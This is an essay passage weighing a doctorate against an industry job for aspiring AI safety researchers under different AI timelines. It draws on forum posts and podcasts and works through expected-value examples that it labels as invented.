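His main argument was about deadlines. Many American ones fall in December, for courses that start the following autumn. Somebody who applies in December 2026 can wait until shortly before autumn 2027 to decide, when they will know more about AI and their own prospects. Missing the deadline usually means waiting until autumn 2028 to start, which is a long delay if timelines are short. Some British programmes take applications in spring from students who have their own funding. Chughtai had applied a year earlier while unsure whether he wanted to do a doctorate. He got a few good offers and became more enthusiastic over the following year, but still hadn't fully committed when he wrote the post.

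Chughtai also argued that a student can leave before the six years are up if the doctorate goes badly or a better job comes up. He admitted that this could upset the supervisor and have "bad second order effects for the safety community". He didn't explain those effects, but an obvious one is that a supervisor who has lost one safety student to a company may hesitate to admit another, which would hurt later applicants. He thought that leaving early was typical of ambitious, independent people in general rather than of safety researchers in particular. That may be true, but a supervisor who has lost a safety student may still be wary of admitting another.

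How much harm this does depends on when the student withdraws. A department can usually offer the place to somebody else in spring but probably can't in August, so the supervisor may go a year without a new student. Leaving in the third year may strand a project that other people depend on. Chughtai recommends telling the supervisor about any doubts once the student has an offer. That reduces the harm, although some supervisors will prefer a student who seems certain to come. Foreign students who withdraw may also lose their right to stay in the country, since it usually depends on their enrolment.

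### Is industry a one-way street?

Zellers chose the academic track partway through a doctorate because people said it was easier to move from academia to industry than the other way. *Working in industry is a one-way street out of academia*, an advice page for graduating doctoral students, explains that a good faculty post requires a steady record of publications. Someone who has spent two years at a company has to compete with postdocs who spent that time doing almost nothing but publishing.

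Students often reply that their future employer encourages publication. The page advises them to ask who on the team has published in the last year, how many papers the median researcher writes, and whether papers count towards promotion. At most companies, researchers can at best get permission to write papers in their own time. Microsoft Research and parts of Google are exceptions. In a 2023 post quoted on the page, machine learning professor Russ Salakhutdinov agreed that going into industry is "usually" a one-way street, but said he saw many company researchers who wanted to return to academia.

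Some people do return to academia, and computing departments hired 55 people from industry in 2025, 13% of their hires. The Computing Research Association says that most of them took teaching and other jobs off the tenure track. However, its figures for 218 new assistant professors show that only 89% came from other universities, postdocs and new doctorates. Some or all of the other 11%, about 24 people, came from companies. In the same year, 935 people with new American doctorates went into industry, so few people return compared with the number who leave. This doesn't show how hard it is to return, because most people at companies never apply for a faculty post.

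Researchers at a company lab that publishes have some advantages when they apply for academic posts. They can get clear credit for mentoring interns, whereas a doctoral student's papers usually carry the supervisor's name too. They can also show that a research agenda is their own. Because they have a salary while they wait for the right post, they can apply several years in a row.

For safety researchers who may want to return to academia, which team they join matters more than whether they join a company. A team that publishes at conferences keeps an academic career possible, but a researcher who runs internal tests of unreleased models may have nothing to show a hiring committee. Returning from OpenAI or DeepMind has probably become harder as both have become stricter about publication. Becoming a professor also has risks. Zellers points out that tenure protects professors from dismissal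 but doesn't make it easy to find another post, whereas AI researchers in industry can change employers quickly.

All of this applies to people who already have doctorates. Someone who joins a company straight from an undergraduate degree can't expect a faculty post afterwards, but can still apply for a doctorate. A year or two of research at a company could provide the evidence of research ability and the recommendation letters that admissions committees want. The main drawbacks are a large pay cut and a later start, which may delay an academic career too long if AI timelines are short.

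### Ways to combine the two

Several arrangements let people spend time in both academia and industry. The rules differ by university and company, so anyone relying on one should get the terms in writing.

| Arrangement | What it keeps open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Company internship during a doctorate | Both routes | A few months away from the thesis, on work the company may not let the student publish |
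| Joint supervision by a professor and a company researcher | Both routes | Two people to satisfy, and possibly company approval for papers |
| Visiting another university or a safety hub during a doctorate | Both routes, through new contacts | Time away from the home group |
| Leave of absence from a doctorate | A return to the degree | Delay, and possible loss of funding or a visa |
| Deferred entry to a doctorate | The place, usually for a year | A later finish, and harm to the supervisor if the student never comes |
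| Fixed-term postdoc at a company | Both routes, if the job is mainly about publishing | Lower pay and less security than a permanent job |
| Deferred faculty post | Both routes, for a year | Possible loss of a hiring slot for the university |

Internships during a doctorate probably keep both routes open with the least sacrifice, because the student never has to give up a place or break a promise. But suitable ones can be hard to find. Zellers applied for company internships throughout the doctorate, never found one that fitted the research, and spent a lot of time at a nonprofit lab instead.

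New professors in Zellers's field often accept a faculty job but defer it for a year to work at a company, recruiting students in the meantime. This has few drawbacks for the professor. Zellers decided against it because wanting to stay at the company after the year seemed likely, and by then the university might have lost the chance to hire somebody else.

Fellowships can also let people try both academia and industry. *Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025) lists mentors from Berkeley and the UK AI Security Institute as well as from AI companies, and some fellows could stay for another 6 to 12 months. A long extension might clash with the start of a doctorate, but a shorter programme can fit before it. For example, someone could apply for doctorates in December 2026, start Anthropic's four-month fellowship in January, finish in May, and enrol in the autumn without deferring. However, American departments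 usually want an answer by mid-April, before most fellows would know whether the company was going to offer them a job. A fellow who accepts a university place and then withdraws in May to take a job would cause the problems that Chughtai admits, but the department would still have some time to find another student.

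## How does the comparison come out for one person?

Anyone choosing between a doctorate and a company job can do the calculation with their own numbers. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, described a simple way to start in a forum post, *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. ("Argmax" is the mathematical name for whichever option scores highest, and the "~" means "roughly".) He had seen many people enter the field, pick up short timelines, and drop everything for projects that might pay off within a few years. He suspected that many of them didn't yet have the skills to contribute much that soon. Instead of telling them what to do, he sometimes gave them four steps:

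1. Write down how likely it is that AGI arrives in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. Write down what you would do if you were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each of the three plans would reduce the risk of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

When Kidd wrote this, 2027 was about four years away, so someone doing the exercise now might use 2030, 2035 and 2045. He told a commenter who expected AGI within five years that other dates would work just as well. He also warned people not to adjust their probabilities to justify a plan they already liked.

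Taken literally, the fourth step is flawed because it scores each plan only at the date it was made for. If someone replaces 2042 with 2040, 2042 and 2044, each date gets about a third of the old probability, and the long-term plan's best score falls by about two thirds even though the person hasn't changed their mind. Adding up each plan's results across all the dates avoids this.

One commenter objected that a plan also changes what a person learns. Someone who is certain when AI will come has no reason to gather evidence about other dates, or about how useful they would be on those dates, so the second step produces plans that ignore the value of that evidence. Kidd recommends revisiting the plan often, but that doesn't help much if the plan hasn't taught the person anything new. For most beginners, the biggest unknown is whether they are good at research, and they can start finding out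 in a few months.

Another commenter thought people overestimate how many years of experience they need before they can contribute. A few people had done useful work within their first year, though most of them already had a machine learning background. Several respected senior researchers had only a few years of experience. A third commenter kept meeting people who were starting doctorates because they assumed they would have no impact if AI came soon. The commenter thought these people were drastically underestimating themselves, partly because they overlooked governance and outreach.

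This is a serious problem for the exercise, because the third step depends on the estimate beginners are least able to make. They could improve it by asking a few potential managers and supervisors what their most recent newcomer achieved in the first year.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone can start either a company job or a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027. They think human research will matter for 3 more years (25% likely), 8 years (40%) or 18 years (35%). The job yields one unit of useful research a year. The doctorate yields half a unit a year while it lasts and 1.5 units a year afterwards.

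| Years for which human research matters | Probability | Output from the job | Output from the doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 40% | 8 | 7 |
| 18 | 35% | 18 | 22 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 10.25 | 10.9 |

In the 8-year scenario, for example, the student produces 2.5 units during the doctorate and 4.5 in the three years after it, for a total of 7, compared with 8 in the job. The doctorate still comes out ahead overall, because its four-unit lead in the longest scenario outweighs its smaller losses in the other two. Someone who planned only for the most likely date, which is 8 years away, would take the job.

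A person who follows this result has a 65% chance of ending up in a scenario where the job would have been better. One of Kidd's commenters worried about the strain of living with such a choice. Someone who would have eight times the impact under long timelines, but thought short ones seven times as likely, would maximise expected impact by spending their days preparing for something they didn't expect, which the commenter thought could be counterproductive. Kidd suggests that people who dislike such gambles choose a plan that achieves something under every timeline, which favours the job in this comparison.

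The doctorate's lead is also small. The two options tie at 8 units each if the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, which are close to Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026.

### Allowing for the growth of the field

So far we have counted a unit of research as equally valuable in every scenario. To allow roughly for neglectedness, we can divide the output in each scenario by how much the field has grown since year 3, when the shortest scenario ends. If the field grows 10% a year, it is 1.6 times as large by year 8 and 4.2 times as large by year 18. The job's average is then 0.75 + 3.2 ÷ 1.6 + 6.3 ÷ 4.2, or about 4.2.

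The table repeats this comparison for several growth rates and for doctorates that raise later output by different amounts. The last column shows how much the graduate would have to produce each year for the two options to tie.

| Growth of the field per year | Job | Doctorate, then 1.5 a year | Doctorate, then 2 a year | Doctorate, then 3 a year | Later output needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
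| None | 10.25 | 10.9 | 13.75 | 19.5 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 21% | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 35% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Growth of only 10% a year is enough to put the job ahead of the original doctorate. A doctorate that doubles later output beats the job at 10% growth but falls behind it at 35%. At 35%, even a doctorate that triples later output is about level with the job.

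*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fitted the 21% rate to its counts of technical researchers. An earlier model by the same writer, mentioned in the comments on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, had 28%. No field can grow at such rates forever. At 35% a year, it would be 90 times as large in year 18 as in year 3. In a 2023 comment on Lawsen's post about doctorates and timelines, Todd guessed that the field was growing by at least 40% a year and would still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived, if that was soon. If the field grows by 35% a year from year 3 to year 8 and by 10% a year after that, the job and the doctorate that doubles later output are almost exactly equal.

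The correction is too large for someone who contributes mainly by training others. Cotton-Barratt's second model, in which work attracts more work, removes most of the penalty for a growing field, so a row near the top of the table is a better fit for a future professor.

It is hard to say how much a doctorate raises later output, because the comparison should be with the same person after five years in the job. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd said that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government post might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. But an employee also gains experience, so only part of such an increase could count in the doctorate's favour. Irpan thought his research ability would have been about the same with or without a doctorate. If so, later output stays at 1 and the job comes out ahead in every row. Gleave would expect a larger effect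 on people who go on to lead research.

### What the example leaves out

The model doesn't count the value of training other people, which could easily change the result for the few students who become professors. It also assumes that the student always finishes the doctorate. If it became clear after two years that human research would matter for only one more year, the student could leave for a company and produce one unit that year instead of half a unit. Being able to leave raises the doctorate's average by only about 0.1. In the 8-year scenario, a student who left after two years would produce 7 units, the same as one who finished.

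The chance of being hired matters more. If the applicant spends a year applying before getting a company job, the job's average falls from 10.25 to 9.25. With the field growing 10% a year, that delay lowers the average from 4.2 to 3.7, below the doctorate's 4.0, which reverses the answer. At 35% growth, the job still comes out ahead, with 1.2 against the doctorate's 1.1.

The example also counts a person's own output, but what matters is the difference they make. A commenter on Kidd's post pointed out that the best plan may be to join a team and help it succeed. An explanation of why a project failed might save 100 other groups from the same mistake, but the person who wrote it would probably score it low in Kidd's third step.

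### Does fit matter more than dates?

Lawsen summarised his post, *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, in the comments. He said that different timelines don't change the expected value of the options very much, but that how well a doctorate suits a person can change its value "by a ton". He meant fit with a particular doctorate as well as with research in general. Programmes differ in how much direction the supervisor gives, how closely the group works together, how many classes the student must take and whether the job the student wants requires the degree.

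Lawsen also objected to treating a doctorate as a delay. He compared it to an entry-level research job, though the first year or two of an American doctorate is often more like school. He cited Alex Turner's thesis and a paper that Collin Burns published in the second year of a doctorate as evidence that students produce real work. Where a career requires the degree, going straight to work leads to a different career rather than to the same job six years sooner.

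He did list reasons for people with short timelines to be wary. If AI arrives soon, it will probably come from scaled-up versions of today's best models, which are harder to work on at a university. He thought doing a doctorate without first checking whether one could go straight into the work looked much more clearly like a mistake.

In a comment on the post, Tristan Cook agreed that fit is important but said Lawsen had not supported its title. Forecast timelines had shortened in the previous few years, so Cook found it very plausible that fewer people in the field should now do doctorates. He suggested thinking of this as a higher "personal fit bar", the level of fit that makes a doctorate worthwhile. Lawsen replied that they probably disagreed about how much the best allocation had changed, but that they disagreed more about whether to start by deciding what share of the community should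 do what. He thought that was usually a bad way to allocate people.

In the invented example, without any correction for growth, the doctorate must raise later output to 1.4 times the job's to break even. If the probabilities change to 50%, 25% and 25%, the break-even figure rises to 1.5 times, a small change compared with the difference between a good supervisor and a bad one. If they change to 80%, 15% and 5%, which might suit someone who accepts Lifland and colleagues' November update, it rises to about 2.5 times.

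So Lawsen is right about ordinary disagreements over dates, and Cook is right about people who expect AI very soon. In the same discussion, Todd similarly thought that moving a median from 25 years to 20 would hardly affect the question, but that the probability of AI within ten years could affect it a lot.

### Can a person change to a long-term plan later?

In his reply to Todd, Lawsen made much the same point as Delaney, that people can switch to long-term plans if AI is late but can't switch to short-term ones once it has arrived. This asymmetry favours acting as if timelines are short. But he also noted that it is easier to leave a doctorate than to get into one, so students whose timelines shorten before AI arrives can still leave. He wasn't sure which effect was larger.

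Another of Kidd's commenters proposed choosing a strategy for the first few years and then reviewing it. In the example, the person could take the job for three years and then reconsider. If it is clear by then that 15 years remain, they do the doctorate and end up with 20.5 units in the longest scenario: 3 from the job, 2.5 from the doctorate and 15 afterwards. If only five years remain, they stay in the job. This plan averages 11.1 units, more than either the job or an immediate doctorate. It also leads at 10% growth, with 4.5 units against 4.2 for the job and 4.0 for the doctorate.

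The advantage depends entirely on knowing after three years which scenario is true. If the person knows only that the shortest scenario didn't happen, starting a doctorate at that point gives an average of 10.1, slightly worse than never doing one. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that the uncertainty probably won't go away until the events are upon us. If he is right, people will rarely get such a clear signal, though even an unclear one would help somewhat.

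The other limit on the asymmetry is that nobody can rush training at the end. Someone who learns in 2040 that human research will matter until 2045 has no time to do a five-year doctorate and use it. The same applies to a field that turns out to be short of research leads, or to a supervisor who had hoped that former students would be training their own students. In the example, waiting three years loses 1.5 units if AI arrives late, even if the person then makes the right choice.

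### Why should a field spread its effort when a person specialises?

If everyone used the same probabilities and calculation, they might all make the same choice, and Kidd asks people to consider what would go wrong if they did. One commenter answered that if everyone did doctorates, the field would produce less research now, leaving the wider machine learning community less to build on. But there would also be less low-quality research, and the students' papers might attract more academics.

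Diminishing returns are the main reason to spread effort across the possible dates. If returns are logarithmic and success is worth the same at every date, it is best to divide a fixed amount of effort in proportion to the probabilities, so a date with a 40% chance gets 40% of the work. With that split, one more person adds about the same amount wherever they go, because the likelier dates already have more people. That person can therefore ignore the probabilities and go where they are most useful. In practice, people working today should lean towards early dates, since others will join in time to work on later ones.

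Cotton-Barratt recommended something similar in a 2017 talk. He thought it made sense, up to a point, for each person to multiply likelihood by leverage and pursue the option with the highest result. But leverage changes as others take the same opportunities, so he wanted people to discuss the ideal portfolio as a group. Each person would then ask where the community falls short of it and what they are comparatively good at. He gave the example of three friends with three tasks. One friend is best at all three but can do only one, so the group has to match people to tasks.

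He also advised against plans that are vaguely good for every timeline, because people notice some opportunities only when they have a specific scenario in mind. He thought most projects, and perhaps a person's whole body of work, should have a main scenario. But the work shouldn't do harm if another scenario comes true. For example, people who loudly announce that AI will certainly come in five years will lose their audience if it takes 25.

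Ord also wants a varied portfolio, in which governments, academics and civil society hedge more against AGI arriving early and the field takes on more slow projects. One example he gives of a slow project is his book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, which he nearly didn't write because he thought AGI might be too close. He says he now meets many people who work on these risks because they read it.

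For long timelines, Ord suggests being less excited about approaches tailored to the specifics of today's world, because the leading companies and the core technology could both be different by 2035. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. A student whose case for a doctorate depends on advanced AI arriving late therefore shouldn't spend all five years of a thesis on a quirk of one current model.

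Greenblatt disagreed in a comment on Ord's Forethought essay, arguing that most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years at perhaps 25%, and within five years at 50%. But he noted in a footnote that by "most people" he might mean most of the labour, weighted by quality. Experienced researchers supply much of that, so many beginners could train for later dates without contradicting his advice.

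### What did Todd advise in 2026?

Todd has rewritten his career guide, *80,000 Hours*, and explained its advice in two podcasts in May 2026. In the one that 80,000 Hours recorded on 7 May, he described three scenarios. In the first, people at the frontier companies are right that they will have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years. In the second, bottlenecks delay it until the early 2030s. In the third, the current approach reaches its limits and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

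He thought younger people should generally focus on the medium-term scenario, while people who are already established can focus on the short one. In his view, a person's ability to help grows over time while AI work becomes less neglected and offers less leverage, and the best year to aim for is where the two curves cross.

That is a loose way to put it. If impact is ability multiplied by leverage, it peaks when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls. Suppose leverage falls in proportion to the growth of the field and the field grows 21% a year. A student who is becoming 50% more useful each year should then aim later, but a senior researcher who is improving by 5% a year should aim for now. (The probability of each date still matters as well.)

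In *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from later that month, Todd said that people should plan around the years that offer them the best opportunities rather than the date of AGI. Those are probably the years just before and after AGI, and they could continue for 10 or 15 years afterwards if the change is slow. He thought everyone should plan at least five or ten years ahead.

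He also argued that training is worthwhile even over a five-year horizon, because someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up the lost work in roughly four or five years. This is slightly optimistic. If they produce nothing during the training year, they need five more years to make up for it, or six in total. They break even within five years only if they do about a fifth of a normal year's work while training. The same calculation for the hypothetical doctorate gives ten years from the start, the upper end of Todd's range. A doctorate that doubled later output would break even after seven and a half years.

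Todd gave this advice about six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the forecasts that followed it. Anyone who accepts those forecasts would put more weight on his first scenario than he seemed to in May.

### An undergraduate

A student who will graduate in 2027 and has never done research won't be able to do much by either route before 2029, so Todd's medium-term scenario is the natural one to plan for. The student should apply for doctorates and company jobs at the same time, because in the invented example a year of failed applications quickly uses up the job's advantage.

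If someone gets both offers, the choice should depend mostly on who would be teaching them. A doctoral place with a good supervisor who works on safety is probably better than an ordinary engineering job, especially for someone who wants to lead research. If the supervisor has no interest in safety, the job is probably better. An independent researcher who commented on Lawsen's post had skipped a doctorate, partly because of the pay. They found it harder to learn rigour and publish papers, but thought the freedom to learn only useful skills was worth it.

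The student should also try research before committing several years to it, for example through a summer project. A commenter on Kidd's post suggested spending about 37% of the available time exploring and then committing, a rule from the mathematics of when to stop searching. For someone who expects to have 15 years, that is five or six years. But the answer depended on when the commenter counted exploring as having begun. Counting previous work as a software engineer left only about three more years, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one. The rule suggests that some exploration is worthwhile even if time is fairly short, but an undergraduate shouldn't trust the exact figure.

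### An experienced engineer

An engineer with eight years of software experience could be useful at a company almost immediately. Suppose the job yields 2 units a year for this person instead of 1, while a doctorate still yields half a unit a year because research is as new to them as to anyone else. To break even, the doctorate would have to raise their later output to 3.2 units a year if the field doesn't grow. With growth of 10%, it would have to raise it to about 4, twice what they would have produced in the job.

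Few doctorates are likely to do that, so the engineer should try for a safety job first, at a company or a nonprofit. Lawsen's warning against starting a doctorate before checking whether one can go straight into safety work applies especially well here. The case for the job would be weaker if AI agents soon took over most engineering, but five years is a long time to spend retraining when the engineer's current skill is losing its value now. The engineer would do better to use that skill while it is scarce and choose more of the experiments each year. A doctorate makes sense mainly for an engineer who wants to be a professor, or who has been rejected from safety jobs for lack of research experience.

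### A doctoral student with a company offer

A student two years into a five-year doctorate should count only the three years that remain, because the first two are gone either way. If the same three scenarios apply from today, finishing gives an average of 12.4 units. Leaving gives 10.25 if the student would produce 1 unit a year at the company, and 12.3 if two years of training have already raised that to 1.2. With growth of 10% a year, finishing gives 4.6, and leaving gives 4.2 at the lower rate of output or 5.1 at the higher one.

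The decision therefore depends on how much of the doctorate's benefit the student already has. A student who has learned to choose good questions and has published a paper or two may gain little from the last three years, while one who has spent two years on classes and a supervisor's project may be about to start the most valuable part. The student could ask the company what job it would give them now and what job it would give them with the degree. If the job would be the same, there is probably little reason to finish the degree first.

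If the company would probably make the offer again in 2029, the student loses less by staying and can still leave if timelines shorten. But companies may hire fewer junior researchers by then, and offers from good safety teams are rare enough that few students can count on a second one. A leave of absence would let the student try the job without giving up the degree. If the university refuses leave and the student thinks the next five years are likely to be the critical ones, they should probably take the job, provided it is on safety and they already have some research of their own to show for the two years.
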